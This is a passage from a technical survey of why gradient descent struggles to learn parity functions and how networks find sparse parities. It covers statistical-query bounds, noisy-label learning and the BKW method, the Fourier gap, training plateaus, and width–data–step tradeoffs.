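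Suppose the inputs have 30 bits and the gradient a learner receives may be wrong by up to 1% of G. The variance bound implies that, at any given weights, at most about one parity in 100,000 has a gradient further than that from the mean. For all the others, the learner may receive the mean itself. If it always does, its weights follow the same path whichever of these parities is the target. Each step along this path can expose only the parities whose gradients are too far from the mean, so 50,000 steps expose fewer than half of all parities. For 50 bits, exposing half would take more than 50 billion steps.

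The learner ends up with the same network for every parity it has not detected, and one network can't correlate well with many parities. By Bessel's inequality, a function with values between −1 and 1 can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 parities.

This argument assumes adversarial errors, which take whatever value best hides the target. So does the formal result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite, although the errors it allows are far smaller than a computer's rounding error. Real batch errors, by contrast, come from actual examples with correct labels and are not chosen to mislead the learner.

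### Random errors and random targets

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversary with random noise and required the learner to reach only slightly more than 50% accuracy on a randomly chosen target. They measured difficulty by cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation, over random inputs, between two functions drawn independently from the class. Two parities have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability of a uniformly random parity is the chance of drawing the same one twice. That chance is 1 in 2ⁿ for parities on arbitrary subsets of n bits and 1 in 19,600 for parities on three bits among 50.

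In their model, each step uses a fresh batch of m examples and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. They proved that

accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + cross-predictability)^¼.

The junk flow J is the sum of the lengths of the steps the network would take if the labels were coin flips. The proof compares training on a parity with training on these random labels. At each step the two gradients differ so little that the added noise hides the difference, so the two final networks are statistically almost indistinguishable. A network trained on coin flips can't predict anything, so neither can the one trained on the parity.

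They obtained a sharper version for parities. Gradient descent on a network of polynomial size (one whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n) fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10), with similar limits on the learning rate and the size of the derivatives. The result holds only for sufficiently large n. At n = 30 the formula would cover only runs of fewer than eight steps, so it can't explain a failed 30-bit experiment. At n = 300 it would cover runs of up to about a billion steps.

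They also explained why each restriction is necessary. A network of unlimited size could have a separate part for every possible target, and an enormous learning rate could make up for a tiny signal. Without noise, a designer could start parts of the network exactly at a peak in the loss, where the slightest push determines which way they move and later steps amplify that movement.

Cross-predictability and the SQ measure of difficulty can differ on whether a class of functions is hard to learn. Abbe and Sandon give the example of a class that combines the 2ⁿ parities with a far larger number of functions that equal the first input bit on all but n inputs. The class is hard for SQ algorithms because it contains the parities. But a function drawn at random from it almost certainly belongs to the larger group, so a learner can predict it on all but n inputs by outputting the first bit.

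Both approaches give the same limit on k. With polynomial resources and a little noise, gradient descent on the full distribution can learn a random parity of k bits only if k stays bounded as n grows, and in that case a suitable network can learn it.

### What single examples reveal

All of these limits come from averaging the gradient over inputs, which removes almost all information about the parity. The gradient on a single example can reveal the whole example. If a linear unit with a bias starts with an output of 0 and is trained on one example with the squared loss, the derivative with respect to the bias is −h(x), which reveals the label. The derivative with respect to weight i is −h(x)xᵢ, which then reveals the input bit. Gaussian elimination can recover the parity from a little more than n such gradients.

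*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), an earlier version of Abbe and Sandon's paper, used this possibility to argue that small gradient variance is not enough to prove that SGD fails. It also predicted that a carefully chosen starting point would let gradient training learn parities. In 2020 Abbe and Sandon proved this for SGD with one example per step.

Their construction uses the network as a computer. Some weights serve as memory, groups of units perform logical operations, and the starting weights ensure that each SGD step writes the intended values into memory without damaging the rest. An example the network already gets right causes no update, so the network would learn from a biased selection of examples. They solved this for general problems by adding random bits to the input, but parities don't require this because elimination works equally well using only the examples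 with label 1.

If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD on some polynomial-size network can learn it almost as accurately. The starting weights depend on the class but not on the particular target, so the designer does not have to know the hidden parity. The construction still works when small random changes are made to the weights at every step, even though changes of that size stop full-batch gradient descent from learning parities.

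Nobody trains networks that start out like this. SGD in this construction carries out another algorithm, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same from ordinary random starting weights. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that networks with ordinary random starting weights fail on parities of many bits even without added noise. Their proofs that SGD fails need extra restrictions. One proof assumes that each step can update only a small number of weights, fewer than about n/log n, each stored with limited precision. Another assumes that random noise disturbs the starting weights and every step, and that the learning rate is small enough. Furman and colleagues cite a later result, from 2021, that extends the SQ limits to SGD with moderate batches and limited numerical precision.

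Ran Raz proved in 2016 that any algorithm that learns parities of n bits from a stream of examples needs either memory proportional to n² or exponentially many examples. Gaussian elimination stores about n equations of n bits each, so it uses about n² bits of memory, or about 900 bits for n = 30.

### When some labels are wrong

Unlike gradient descent, elimination relies on every label being correct. In learning parity with noise, each label is flipped with some fixed probability below ½. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the hidden subset and the inputs are uniformly random.

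Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and a sum of t equations is correct only if an even number of them contain errors, which happens with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8ᵗ. Solving for one bit of a random system in n unknowns takes a sum of about n/2 equations. The recovered bit is correct about 52% of the time for n = 30 and about 50.0007% of the time for n = 100.

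At small sizes, a learner can get around this by solving many random sets of equations and testing each solution on further examples. A set of 30 equations is free of errors about 4% of the time, but for 1,000 bits, the chance of an error-free set is about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a better method in 2003. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) summarises its main idea as reaching each answer by adding as few equations as possible. For 30 bits, it could work as follows.

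1. Divide the 30 positions into three blocks of ten, and sort the examples by the contents of the last block, which has 1,024 possible patterns.
2. In each group, choose one example and add it, modulo 2, to all the others, labels included. The last block of every sum is now all zeros. This uses up at most 1,024 examples.
3. Do the same with the middle block. Each remaining string is a sum of four original examples and has ones only in the first block.
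4. Collect the strings with a single 1. If it is at position j, the label is a noisy answer to the question of whether bit j belongs to S. Take a majority vote.

A sum of four equations is right about 70% of the time, so a majority vote over 25 such sums is correct about 98% of the time. Each pattern of the first block appears on average once in 1,024 strings, so about 30,000 examples are enough to get 25 sums for each of the first ten bits. Repeating the procedure with the blocks in another order finds the remaining bits.

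For larger n, the best number of blocks grows with log n, and the method needs time and examples on the order of 2^(c·n/log n) for some constant c. This is less than trying all 2ⁿ subsets, but it still grows faster than any polynomial. Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 variant needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer to run.

The method also shows that a learner can tolerate noise without being an SQ algorithm. If S is known to lie within the first log n · log log n positions, the method runs in polynomial time. The number of candidate parities still grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no SQ algorithm can learn them efficiently.

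Cryptographers use the difficulty of learning a parity from noisy labels to encrypt messages. Suppose two people share a secret set S. To send one bit, the sender draws random strings, computes the parity of each over S, flips a few of the results at random, and adds the message bit to all of them modulo 2. The receiver recovers the bit by subtracting the parities and taking a majority vote. An eavesdropper has only random strings with noisy labels. The scheme is safe only if nobody can find S quickly, which is assumed but not proven. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure* uses the same assumption to show that a different learning problem is hard. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) is part of an effort to better justify the assumption when errors are rare.

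Work on noisy equations in 2026 was mostly on variants of the problem. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems* is about refutation, which means certifying that no solution satisfies many more than half of the equations in a system. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives an algorithm for systems in which each equation involves only k unknowns. The algorithm can use extra examples to reduce computing time. In sparse parity, by contrast, each equation involves many unknowns, but the hidden set is small.

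In late 2026, Anthropic announced a new attack on lattice cryptography, which involves a related family of problems with noisy equations over larger numbers instead of bits. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, the attack affects the post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA only in theory, because it would take a "galactic" amount of computing power.

Wrong labels do much less damage to gradient descent. Flipping 10% of labels at random multiplies the correlation between the label and any other quantity by 0.8, so the part of the population gradient that depends on the target shrinks by a fifth. Kearns devised statistical queries to provide this kind of robustness. Abbe and Sandon point out that the noise in their theorem is different because it affects the weights and can be exponentially small. Label noise that small would almost never flip a label, so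 elimination would still work.

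## How does a network find a few relevant bits?

The limits on gradient descent do not rule out learning parities of a few bits. When k is small and fixed, the part of the gradient that depends on the target shrinks only as a power of n, so a feasible number of examples is enough to detect it. Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn these parities with ordinary training, then worked out which part of the gradient contains the information about the relevant bits.

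### A sweep of small problems

The experiments used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four decided the label. Every step used fresh examples, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two. Combining these settings with three distributions of starting weights, three loss functions and fifteen architecture settings gave 13,365 combinations. Each combination ran 25 times at each of four learning rates between 0.001 and 1. At its best learning rate, every combination reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least five of the 25 runs.

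Six of the fifteen settings were networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units and either ReLU or zᵏ as the activation. Eight had a single neuron, which can compute a parity by itself using an unusual activation such as a sine or a zigzag. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs together.

Five successful runs out of 25 is a lenient threshold, but with large enough batches nearly all runs in these settings succeeded. Three other settings were more fragile and needed batches of at least 16. Two were networks with only k hidden units, the minimum for a parity of k bits, and the third was a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The transformer also needed Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, because plain SGD worked only on a few very small problems.

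The networks succeeded in fewer than c · n^(αk) steps, where n is the number of input bits, k is the number of relevant bits, and c and α are small constants that depend on the architecture. Doubling n therefore multiplies the bound by 2^(αk), which grows with k. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm that makes T queries with tolerance τ needs T/τ² to be at least of order nᵏ. The networks came near this limit although their design did not favour functions that depend on few bits.

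The power law held only for small n. In longer tests, with 1,000 runs for each problem size, the exponent rose as n grew, so the results do not show that training stays near the SQ limit on large inputs.

Transformers still do worse than plain layered networks on some harder parities. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared the two when about half of the input bits were relevant. The transformers handled wrong labels better but had more trouble with long parities, despite having about 35 times as many parameters. The networks also differed in learning rate and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

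### Evidence against blind search

In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues report several results that count against one possible explanation, "stumbling in the dark", in which training wanders at random until it hits the right set.

A blind search doesn't use its earlier guesses, so each guess is equally likely to succeed. If it tested one random set per step on the problem with three relevant bits among 50, about 50 in a million runs would succeed on the first step and about 50,000 within the first 1,000 steps. Barak and colleagues trained a million networks, and none succeeded near the start or far more quickly than usual, though some took far longer.

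The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights. Networks trained from the same starting weights on different random examples had similar error curves. If the randomness of the batches had driven the search, the times would have varied more.

They also tried to speed up the search by adding hidden units. If each unit amounted to an independent random guess, a network with a thousand times as many units would finish about a thousand times sooner. They varied the width from 1 to 3 million on problems with three relevant bits among 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs each. Beyond a moderate width, the time to success levelled off, and extra units mainly made very slow runs rarer.

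The networks seem very unlikely to be carrying out a hidden version of Gaussian elimination, because elimination breaks down when labels are wrong. Networks with 100 ReLU units found three relevant bits among 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, wrong labels shrink every correlation with the label to 2% of its original size, so training needs many more examples, but the relevant bits still stand out on average.

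### What one neuron's gradient contains

A single ReLU neuron with n inputs (n odd), no bias, and every weight equal to 1 has the sum of the bits as its total input. Its correlation loss is minus the label times the output, so the loss is lower when the output is large on inputs with label +1 and small on the others.

1. If weight i increases slightly, the output changes at the rate xᵢ when the sum of the inputs is positive, and does not change otherwise.
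2. A gradient step therefore changes weight i by the learning rate times the average of y · xᵢ · [sum > 0], where y is the label and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not.
3. The bracket equals ½ + ½ · majority(x), where the majority is over all n bits.
4. The label is the product of the bits in S. If i belongs to S, multiplying by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If i does not belong to S, multiplying by xᵢ adds a bit and leaves a product of k + 1 bits.

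For k of at least 2, the constant ½ averages out, so each weight changes by half the learning rate times a Fourier coefficient of majority. The coefficient has order k − 1 (it is for a set of k − 1 bits) if the input is relevant, and order k + 1 if it is not. The neuron can't compute the parity, but the two coefficients usually differ in size, which distinguishes the inputs in S from the rest. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap.

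The case of five bits, two of them relevant, is small enough to work out by hand. Majority depends on bit 1 only when the other four bits tie, which happens in 6 of their 16 patterns, so its correlation with bit 1 is 6/16 = 0.375. The product of bits 1, 2 and 3 can also correlate with majority only in these six ties. In a tie, majority equals bit 1, so majority times the product is x₂x₃. Bits 2 and 3 are equal in two of the ties and different in four, so x₂x₃ averages −1/3 over them, and the correlation is −1/3 · 0.375 = −0.125.

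One step thus raises the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 16, the relevant weights go from 1 to 4 and the others from 1 to 0. A second neuron whose weights all start at −1 ends with −4 on the relevant bits and 0 elsewhere. The first neuron now outputs 8 when both relevant bits are +1, the second outputs 8 when both are −1, and otherwise both output 0. Adding the outputs and subtracting 4 gives 4 · x₁x₂, whose sign is the parity. This network finds the relevant bits in one step, given the exact population gradient and a learning rate chosen to suit the example.

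### Why the signal fades as inputs grow

The textbook formula for majority's coefficients, which *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) restates from Ryan O'Donnell's book on Boolean functions, extends the calculation to any odd n. For 51 bits it gives these values:

| Relevant bits (k) | Coefficient for relevant inputs | Coefficient for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.112 | −0.0023 |
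| 4 | −0.0023 | 0.00015 |
| 6 | 0.00015 | −0.000016 |

When n is at least a few times k, relevant inputs have coefficients larger in magnitude than those of irrelevant inputs, by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). But both shrink steeply as k grows. Barak and colleagues proved that when n is at least 4k and k is even, the gap is at least 0.03 · (n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2), so two more relevant bits make the guaranteed gap about n times smaller. The sign also alternates as k grows, so a step may lower the relevant weights instead of raising them, but S can still be found from which weights move furthest.

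If k is odd, both coefficients have even order, and all of majority's even-order coefficients are zero, so this neuron gets no signal. They are zero because flipping all the tied bits gives another tie and reverses the sign of any product of an odd number of them, which makes these products cancel. A bias breaks the symmetry by moving the neuron's threshold away from zero. Barak and colleagues found that without biases some of their networks failed when k was odd.

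The choice of activation involves a similar trade-off between how easily a network can represent a parity and how easily it can find one. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, which makes the majority function appear in the gradient. The activation zᵏ represents a parity easily, but its slope is smooth, which tends to weaken the Fourier gap.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, build on the majority neuron and show that giving each neuron fewer inputs can strengthen the signal. With four relevant bits among 51, a majority neuron with 11 inputs has a coefficient of size 0.027 for relevant inputs, about twelve times the 0.0023 of a neuron with all 51. But a neuron helps to detect a relevant bit only if its inputs include the other three. A random choice of 11 inputs does so about once in 126 tries, so the network needs many more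 neurons. After training has found S, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough to represent the parity, however large n is.

### From the signal to a trained network

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove that SGD can train a whole ReLU network on a sparse parity. The proof requires k to be even, n to be odd and much larger than k⁴, and every starting weight to be +1 or −1 at random. The random signs change the direction in which each weight moves but not how far it moves, so the gap remains.

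The network consists of pairs of neurons that start out identical except for their opposite output weights, so it initially outputs 0 for every input. At that point, the hinge loss and the correlation loss have the same gradient. Training has two stages.

The first step uses a very large batch, of order nᵏ · log n examples, to estimate the gradient precisely. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, is at its maximum for this one step, so it erases the starting weights and leaves only a scaled copy of the gradient. The new weights are large on the k relevant inputs and close to zero elsewhere.

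After that, the first layer stays fixed and SGD trains only the output weights. This stage is easy because the loss is convex in those weights, so there are no bad local minima. It succeeds if the first step has produced k suitable neurons, with equal weights on the relevant bits and evenly spaced biases. Each of these neurons switches on at a different count of ones, and the output layer combines them into a parity, much as in the construction from the 1960s. A neuron is suitable only if its k relevant weights start with the same sign, so the required width grows roughly as 2ᵏ but does not depend on n.

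The theorem recovers the whole set S from one step, so it explains more about where the information is than about how ordinary training collects it. In the experiments, training also succeeded with a batch size of 1 and with uniform or Gaussian starting weights. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound* later proved that sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, can learn sparse parities with about n^(k−1) examples, fewer than the theorem of Barak and colleagues requires.

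A rough calculation suggests how small batches can work. With four relevant bits among 51, the average update to a relevant weight is about 0.0011 per step, in units of the learning rate. With 32 examples per batch, the random error in each update is about 0.125, roughly a hundred times larger. But the average updates add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the errors partly cancel and grow only in proportion to its square root. The two totals become equal after about 12,000 steps.

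That calculation assumes the weights stay near their starting values, so that every batch estimates the same gradient. In real training the weights move and the gradient changes with them, which Barak and colleagues suspect is why the exponent rises on larger problems. The drift can also help. When they computed exact gradients over all possible inputs for small problems, the Fourier gap in a sine neuron grew during training. They also found gaps of about the same size as majority's in a fair share of ReLU neurons with uniform or Gaussian starting weights, though only for 15 input bits. They did not prove that such gaps exist for general weights, because a proof needs lower bounds on Fourier coefficients, which mathematicians have studied much less than upper bounds.

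### Why the error curve stays flat

The relevant weights gain on the others from the first step, yet the error barely moves for most of the run. Barak and colleagues explained why using a version of the PolyNet simple enough to solve exactly.

One network divides the n inputs into k equal blocks, each assumed to contain exactly one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs in each block and outputs the product of the k sums. With the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, so those weights never change. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

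Suppose that k = 3 and all the weights start at 1. The three relevant weights stay equal, and their common value w obeys

w′ = w²,

where w′ is the rate of growth. The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1. The weight reaches 2 at t = ½, so half of the time has passed before it has even doubled. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 20 at t = 0.95.

The accuracy lags further behind. Suppose the input has 300 bits, so each block has 100. The relevant bit contributes +w or −w to its block's sum, while the other 99 bits contribute a random total whose typical size is 10. Until w gets close to 10, the sign of the sum mostly reflects irrelevant bits. At w = 2, a block's sign agrees with its relevant bit 58% of the time and disagrees 42%, an advantage of 0.16. The network's answer depends on all three signs, so its advantage is 0.16³, or about 0.004, and its accuracy is 50.2%.

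| Share of time passed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 30 | 99.6% |

The error barely changes for the first three quarters of the run and then drops suddenly, although the weight follows a single smooth curve throughout. The weight's early progress is hard to see in the error because the weight grows faster as it gets larger, and because accuracy depends on the product of several small advantages.

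For k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of time spent with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks grow. The remaining share shrinks in proportion to (n/k)^(1 − k/2), so for k = 4, doubling the block size halves it. The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps and random starting weights, when the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, which happens half the time. They also proved that SGD with a learning rate that adapts during training learns on this network with any batch size, including 1, in a number of steps of order (n/k)^(2k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors.

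The weights reach infinity because the correlation loss keeps falling as the output grows. They would level off with a loss that stops falling, such as the hinge loss. Ordinary networks also don't assign one relevant bit to each block, so the model is a plausible explanation of their plateaus rather than a proof.

Learning a sparse parity usually looks sudden, but in networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units and the activation zᵏ, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. It fell faster with more units and larger batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size. Barak and colleagues left open why the two activations differ.

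### Measuring the hidden progress

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity, computed from the current state of training, that helps predict how much longer training will take. A blind search has no progress measure, because its past failures don't help predict when it will succeed.

The most direct measure of progress is the size of the weights on the relevant inputs. In plots for a single sine neuron and for a network of ten ReLU units, these weights gradually grow relative to the irrelevant ones while the loss stays flat. The loss starts to fall only once they are larger than all the irrelevant weights. This measure is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know S, because they can't tell which weights to watch.

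A second measure, the largest distance that any first-layer weight has moved from its starting value, avoids that problem. If the gradient were pure noise, this distance would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. If the gradient consistently pushes a weight in one direction, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Barak and colleagues plotted this distance for training on a parity and on noise, and the two curves separated well before the loss changed.

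The Fourier gap is a third measure, but computing it exactly requires averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs, which is practical only for small n. A progress measure is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a program that tested the candidate sets in a fixed order would also have one, its position in the list. The measures rule out a search without memory, but the evidence for the Fourier gap as the mechanism comes from the gradient calculation.

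A later study by Merrill and colleagues (2023) traced the drop in error on sparse parity to rapid growth in the weights of a small group of neurons.

Networks can also make progress while the loss stays flat on targets other than parity. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose targets depend on a few directions in a space of Gaussian inputs. Kumar periodically fitted new output weights to the current hidden units and measured the error, without putting those weights into the network. In one experiment, this error fell from 0.83 to 0.46 in 200 training steps, while the network's own loss stayed close to its starting value of about 1. The hidden units had therefore become useful before the output layer used them. Kumar also proved that this can happen in ReLU networks for a particular family of targets. The proof assumes exact population gradients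 and very small starting weights, and gives no practical estimate of the time or width required.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that a similar sequence occurs under a different training rule. The loss stays within 1% of its starting value up to a chosen time, the network picks out the relevant directions, and a substantial drop in the loss comes later. Features can also improve after a network has fitted its training examples, as in grokking. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 31. Over a window of training chosen in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new examples rose from zero to above 90%.

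### Why fixed features are not enough

The Fourier gap helps only if the hidden weights move. In the kernel regime they barely move, so the network can only reweight a fixed set of features, which are the derivatives of its initial output with respect to each parameter. The random initial weights determine these features before the network receives any labels, so the same features must be used for every possible S.

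A narrow network can't find the relevant bits using only the features it starts with. A network with 50 inputs and ten ReLU units has 520 parameters: 500 input weights, ten biases and ten output weights. It starts with one feature per parameter, so its features span at most 520 perpendicular axes. There are 19,600 parities of three bits among 50, all perpendicular to one another. By Bessel's inequality, the squared projections of these parities onto any one axis add up to at most 1, so the total over all the axes is at most 520. On average, then, the initial features can reproduce at most 520/19,600, or 2.7%, of a parity, measured by squared error. Yet the networks that Barak and colleagues trained with ten ReLU units learned parities of three bits among 50. Their hidden units must have changed to pick out the right inputs, which is called feature learning.

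In a more extreme case, a single sine neuron with only about as many parameters as inputs also learned sparse parities. Any fixed set of so few features could cover at most a tiny share of the possible targets.

Squared error is a strict standard, because a classifier only needs to get the sign of its output right. Barak and colleagues also state a version for the hinge loss, based on earlier results about kernels. Suppose there are D fixed features, the vector of their values has norm at most 1 for every input, and the vector of weights on them has norm at most R. If D · R² is less than ε² times the number of candidate sets, then there is at least one parity on which every such predictor has a loss above 1 − ε. Outputting 0 everywhere gives a loss of 1. For the 520 features and ε = ½, the theorem applies whenever R is below about 3.

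Very large weights on the features or a wide enough network could in principle get around this bound. A network with 1,000 ReLU units on 50 inputs has 52,000 parameters, more than the number of candidate sets, so the counting argument no longer rules it out. Success at that width does not by itself prove that the network learned features.

Other theorems also separate fixed from learned features. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows that, for a family of parity-like problems, a fixed-feature model can reach a small loss only if its number of features or the size of its weights is exponential in k. For gradient descent on uniformly random inputs, its width and sample bounds match those of Barak and colleagues. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) uses an input distribution that reveals some information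 about S. On this distribution, gradient descent learns the parity, while every kernel method with polynomially many features and polynomially large weights has a hinge loss of at least ⅓.

Feature learning can also require several layers to change together. Barak and colleagues built deeper networks whose units square their inputs. One layer can compute parities of two bits, and two layers can compute parities of four bits by combining pairs. If the first layer trains alone on a parity of more than two bits, its population gradient is zero, because a sum of products of at most two bits has no correlation with a longer parity. When all layers train together, the later layers multiply the first layer's outputs, so the first layer's gradient involves products of more bits.

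This was enough in small experiments. Networks with two squaring layers, the first with two units and the second with one, learned parities of up to four bits among 10, 20 or 30 input bits. All ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps. Networks with three squaring layers likewise learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps, and of seven or eight bits in a few longer runs. As expected, networks failed when the parity had more bits than their layers could express.

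## How many examples, steps and neurons does a sparse parity take?

In principle, a learner needs only about k log n examples to find the hidden set S, because there are at most about nᵏ possible sets and each example rules out roughly half of the wrong ones. For ten relevant bits among 50, there are about 10 billion sets, and 40 random examples almost always leave only one that fits. But a statistical query (SQ) learner needs work on the order of nᵏ, roughly as much as testing every set.

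Gaussian elimination avoids that work if every label is correct, but most researchers believe that no learner can avoid it once a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. The gap also extends beyond SQ learners and parity. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the fastest known algorithms for learning an arbitrary function of k hidden bits from random examples take time nᶜᵏ for some constant c. If the learner can choose its own inputs, the time falls to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. For a parity, flipping one bit of an input changes the label exactly when that bit belongs to S, so n + 1 chosen inputs reveal the whole set.

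Because of this gap, no single number describes how hard a sparse parity is to learn. Forty examples may determine the answer without giving a learner a practical way to find it. More examples, neurons or training steps can each shorten the search.

### A bound on four resources at once

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, restated the SQ limit as a bound on the resources of a training run. Suppose that

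r · T / (τ² · δ) ≤ ½ · (number of sets of k bits among n),

where

- r is the number of trainable parameters, which counts every weight and bias and not just the neurons
- T is the number of training steps
- τ is the largest error in any entry of the gradient, on a scale where no derivative of the network's output exceeds 1
- δ is the largest chance, over the random starting weights, that the run has picked up any trace of the target, so it limits the chance of success.

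Then for at least one of the possible parities, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps of training do not depend on the target.

The errors here are adversarial, as in the SQ lower bounds, and each may be as large as τ. A batch of B examples estimates a gradient entry to within about 1/√B, so a precision of τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples per step. The theorem applies to fresh batches and to a fixed training set large enough for this precision.

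The proof adds up the target's squared signal over a whole run. In each gradient entry, the squared signal averaged over all candidate targets is at most 1/N, where N is the number of candidates. A run has r · T gradient entries, so the squared signals add up to at most r · T / N on average over targets. If that total is small compared with τ² · δ, some target almost always has signals too weak to exceed the permitted error. The errors can then cancel the signals, and the weights move as if every label were 0.

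The bound varies greatly with k. The table gives its value for a network with 50 inputs and ten ReLU units (520 parameters), assuming a gradient error of 0.1 (about 100 examples per step) and a 50% chance of success.

| Relevant bits (k) | Possible sets | Steps that the bound rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | none |
| 4 | 230,300 | 1 |
| 6 | 15.9 million | 76 |
| 8 | 537 million | 2,581 |
| 10 | 10.3 billion | about 49,000 |

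For three bits the bound excludes almost nothing, so it can't explain how long training takes on the small problems in most experiments. For ten bits it rules out any run of the kind shown that is shorter than 49,000 steps. A layer of 1,000 units has a hundred times as many parameters, so the bound rules out only runs shorter than about 490 steps. The bound therefore allows wide networks to learn faster, but doesn't prove that they do.

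Brute-force search shows how the four quantities trade off. A learner that tests all the sets needs only rough averages, and therefore few examples, but takes about nᵏ steps. Testing many sets at once takes fewer steps but more parameters. Testing only a random tenth of the sets takes a tenth of the steps but succeeds about one time in ten. Edelman and colleagues asked whether neural networks have similar tradeoffs.

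### Wide layers as a parallel search

Their method starts each hidden neuron with s randomly chosen input weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0. All the weights can change during training. The Fourier gap is larger for a neuron with few active inputs, as long as those include the inputs that the parity depends on. A wider layer is more likely to contain such a neuron.

In the "over-sparse" regime, s is larger than k, and a lucky neuron is one whose active inputs include all of S. With four relevant bits among 51, the signal of a neuron with 11 active inputs is twelve times stronger. The number of examples it needs scales with the inverse square of the signal, so it falls by a factor of about 140. But only about one neuron in 757 has all four relevant bits among its 11 inputs.

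The unlucky neurons do little harm. If two or more relevant bits are missing from a neuron's active inputs, its population gradient is zero, because flipping one of the missing bits reverses the label without changing whether the neuron is on, so the contributions cancel. If one bit is missing, only that bit's weight receives a signal. In the proof, after the first step, negative biases keep the unlucky neurons' output at 0 for every input.

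For even k, Edelman and colleagues proved that this training succeeds with a width of order (n/s)ᵏ and about (s/k)^(k−1) · n² log n examples, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on n. When s is a fixed fraction of n, the width is independent of n and the number of examples is of order n^(k+1), ignoring logarithms. This is the earlier result of Barak and colleagues for dense starting weights. When s stays constant as n grows, n² log n examples are enough, but the layer needs about nᵏ neurons. Edelman and colleagues add that setting small gradient entries to zero would reduce the factor n² log n to log n.

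In the "under-sparse" regime, s is smaller than k, and a neuron is lucky if all of its s inputs are relevant. Its other weights start at a tiny positive value instead of 0. Suppose a neuron has two large weights, both on relevant bits. When those bits are equal, they determine whether the neuron is on. When they differ, they cancel, and the majority of the remaining bits determines it. The product of the two bits is then −1, so the label equals minus the parity of the other k − 2 relevant bits. This leaves a smaller parity problem, with k − 2 relevant bits among n − 2.

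With four relevant bits among 201, a neuron that starts with two of them has a signal for the other two that is 100 times as strong as in a dense neuron, so detecting it takes about 1/10,000 as many examples. About one neuron in 3,350 starts this way. In general, if the useful neurons start with s of the k relevant bits, this method needs about (n/k)^s neurons and (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples, so their product stays at about (n/k)^(k−1) as s varies.

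For this regime, Edelman and colleagues proved only the weaker guarantee that some part of the network approximately computes the parity after one gradient step. They did not prove that further training would isolate that part, because weight decay would have to remove the large irrelevant weights of the unlucky neurons without damaging the good ones. Their proofs also don't cover s close to k.

### The measured frontier

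Edelman and colleagues then tested ordinary training in about 200,000 runs. The problems had 50 to 300 input bits, three or four of them relevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 ReLU units. They trained on fixed sets of 100 to a million examples, in batches of 32, for up to 100,000 steps. Half of the settings used standard dense random starting weights, and the other half started each neuron with only two non-zero weights. The researchers trained 50 networks per setting and counted a run as successful if its error on 10,000 new strings fell to 10% or less.

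Wider networks succeeded on smaller datasets, with a clear boundary between success and failure. At some dataset sizes, widening the network raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, and networks learned perfectly from far fewer than nᵏ examples. Extra width never hurt, apart from differences within random error. It also reduced the number of training steps, although a wider network has more capacity to memorise its training set. Sparse starting weights extended the range of success further, especially for large n, where standard weights no longer worked. Two non-zero weights per neuron worked best, for reasons that Edelman and colleagues say they don't fully understand.

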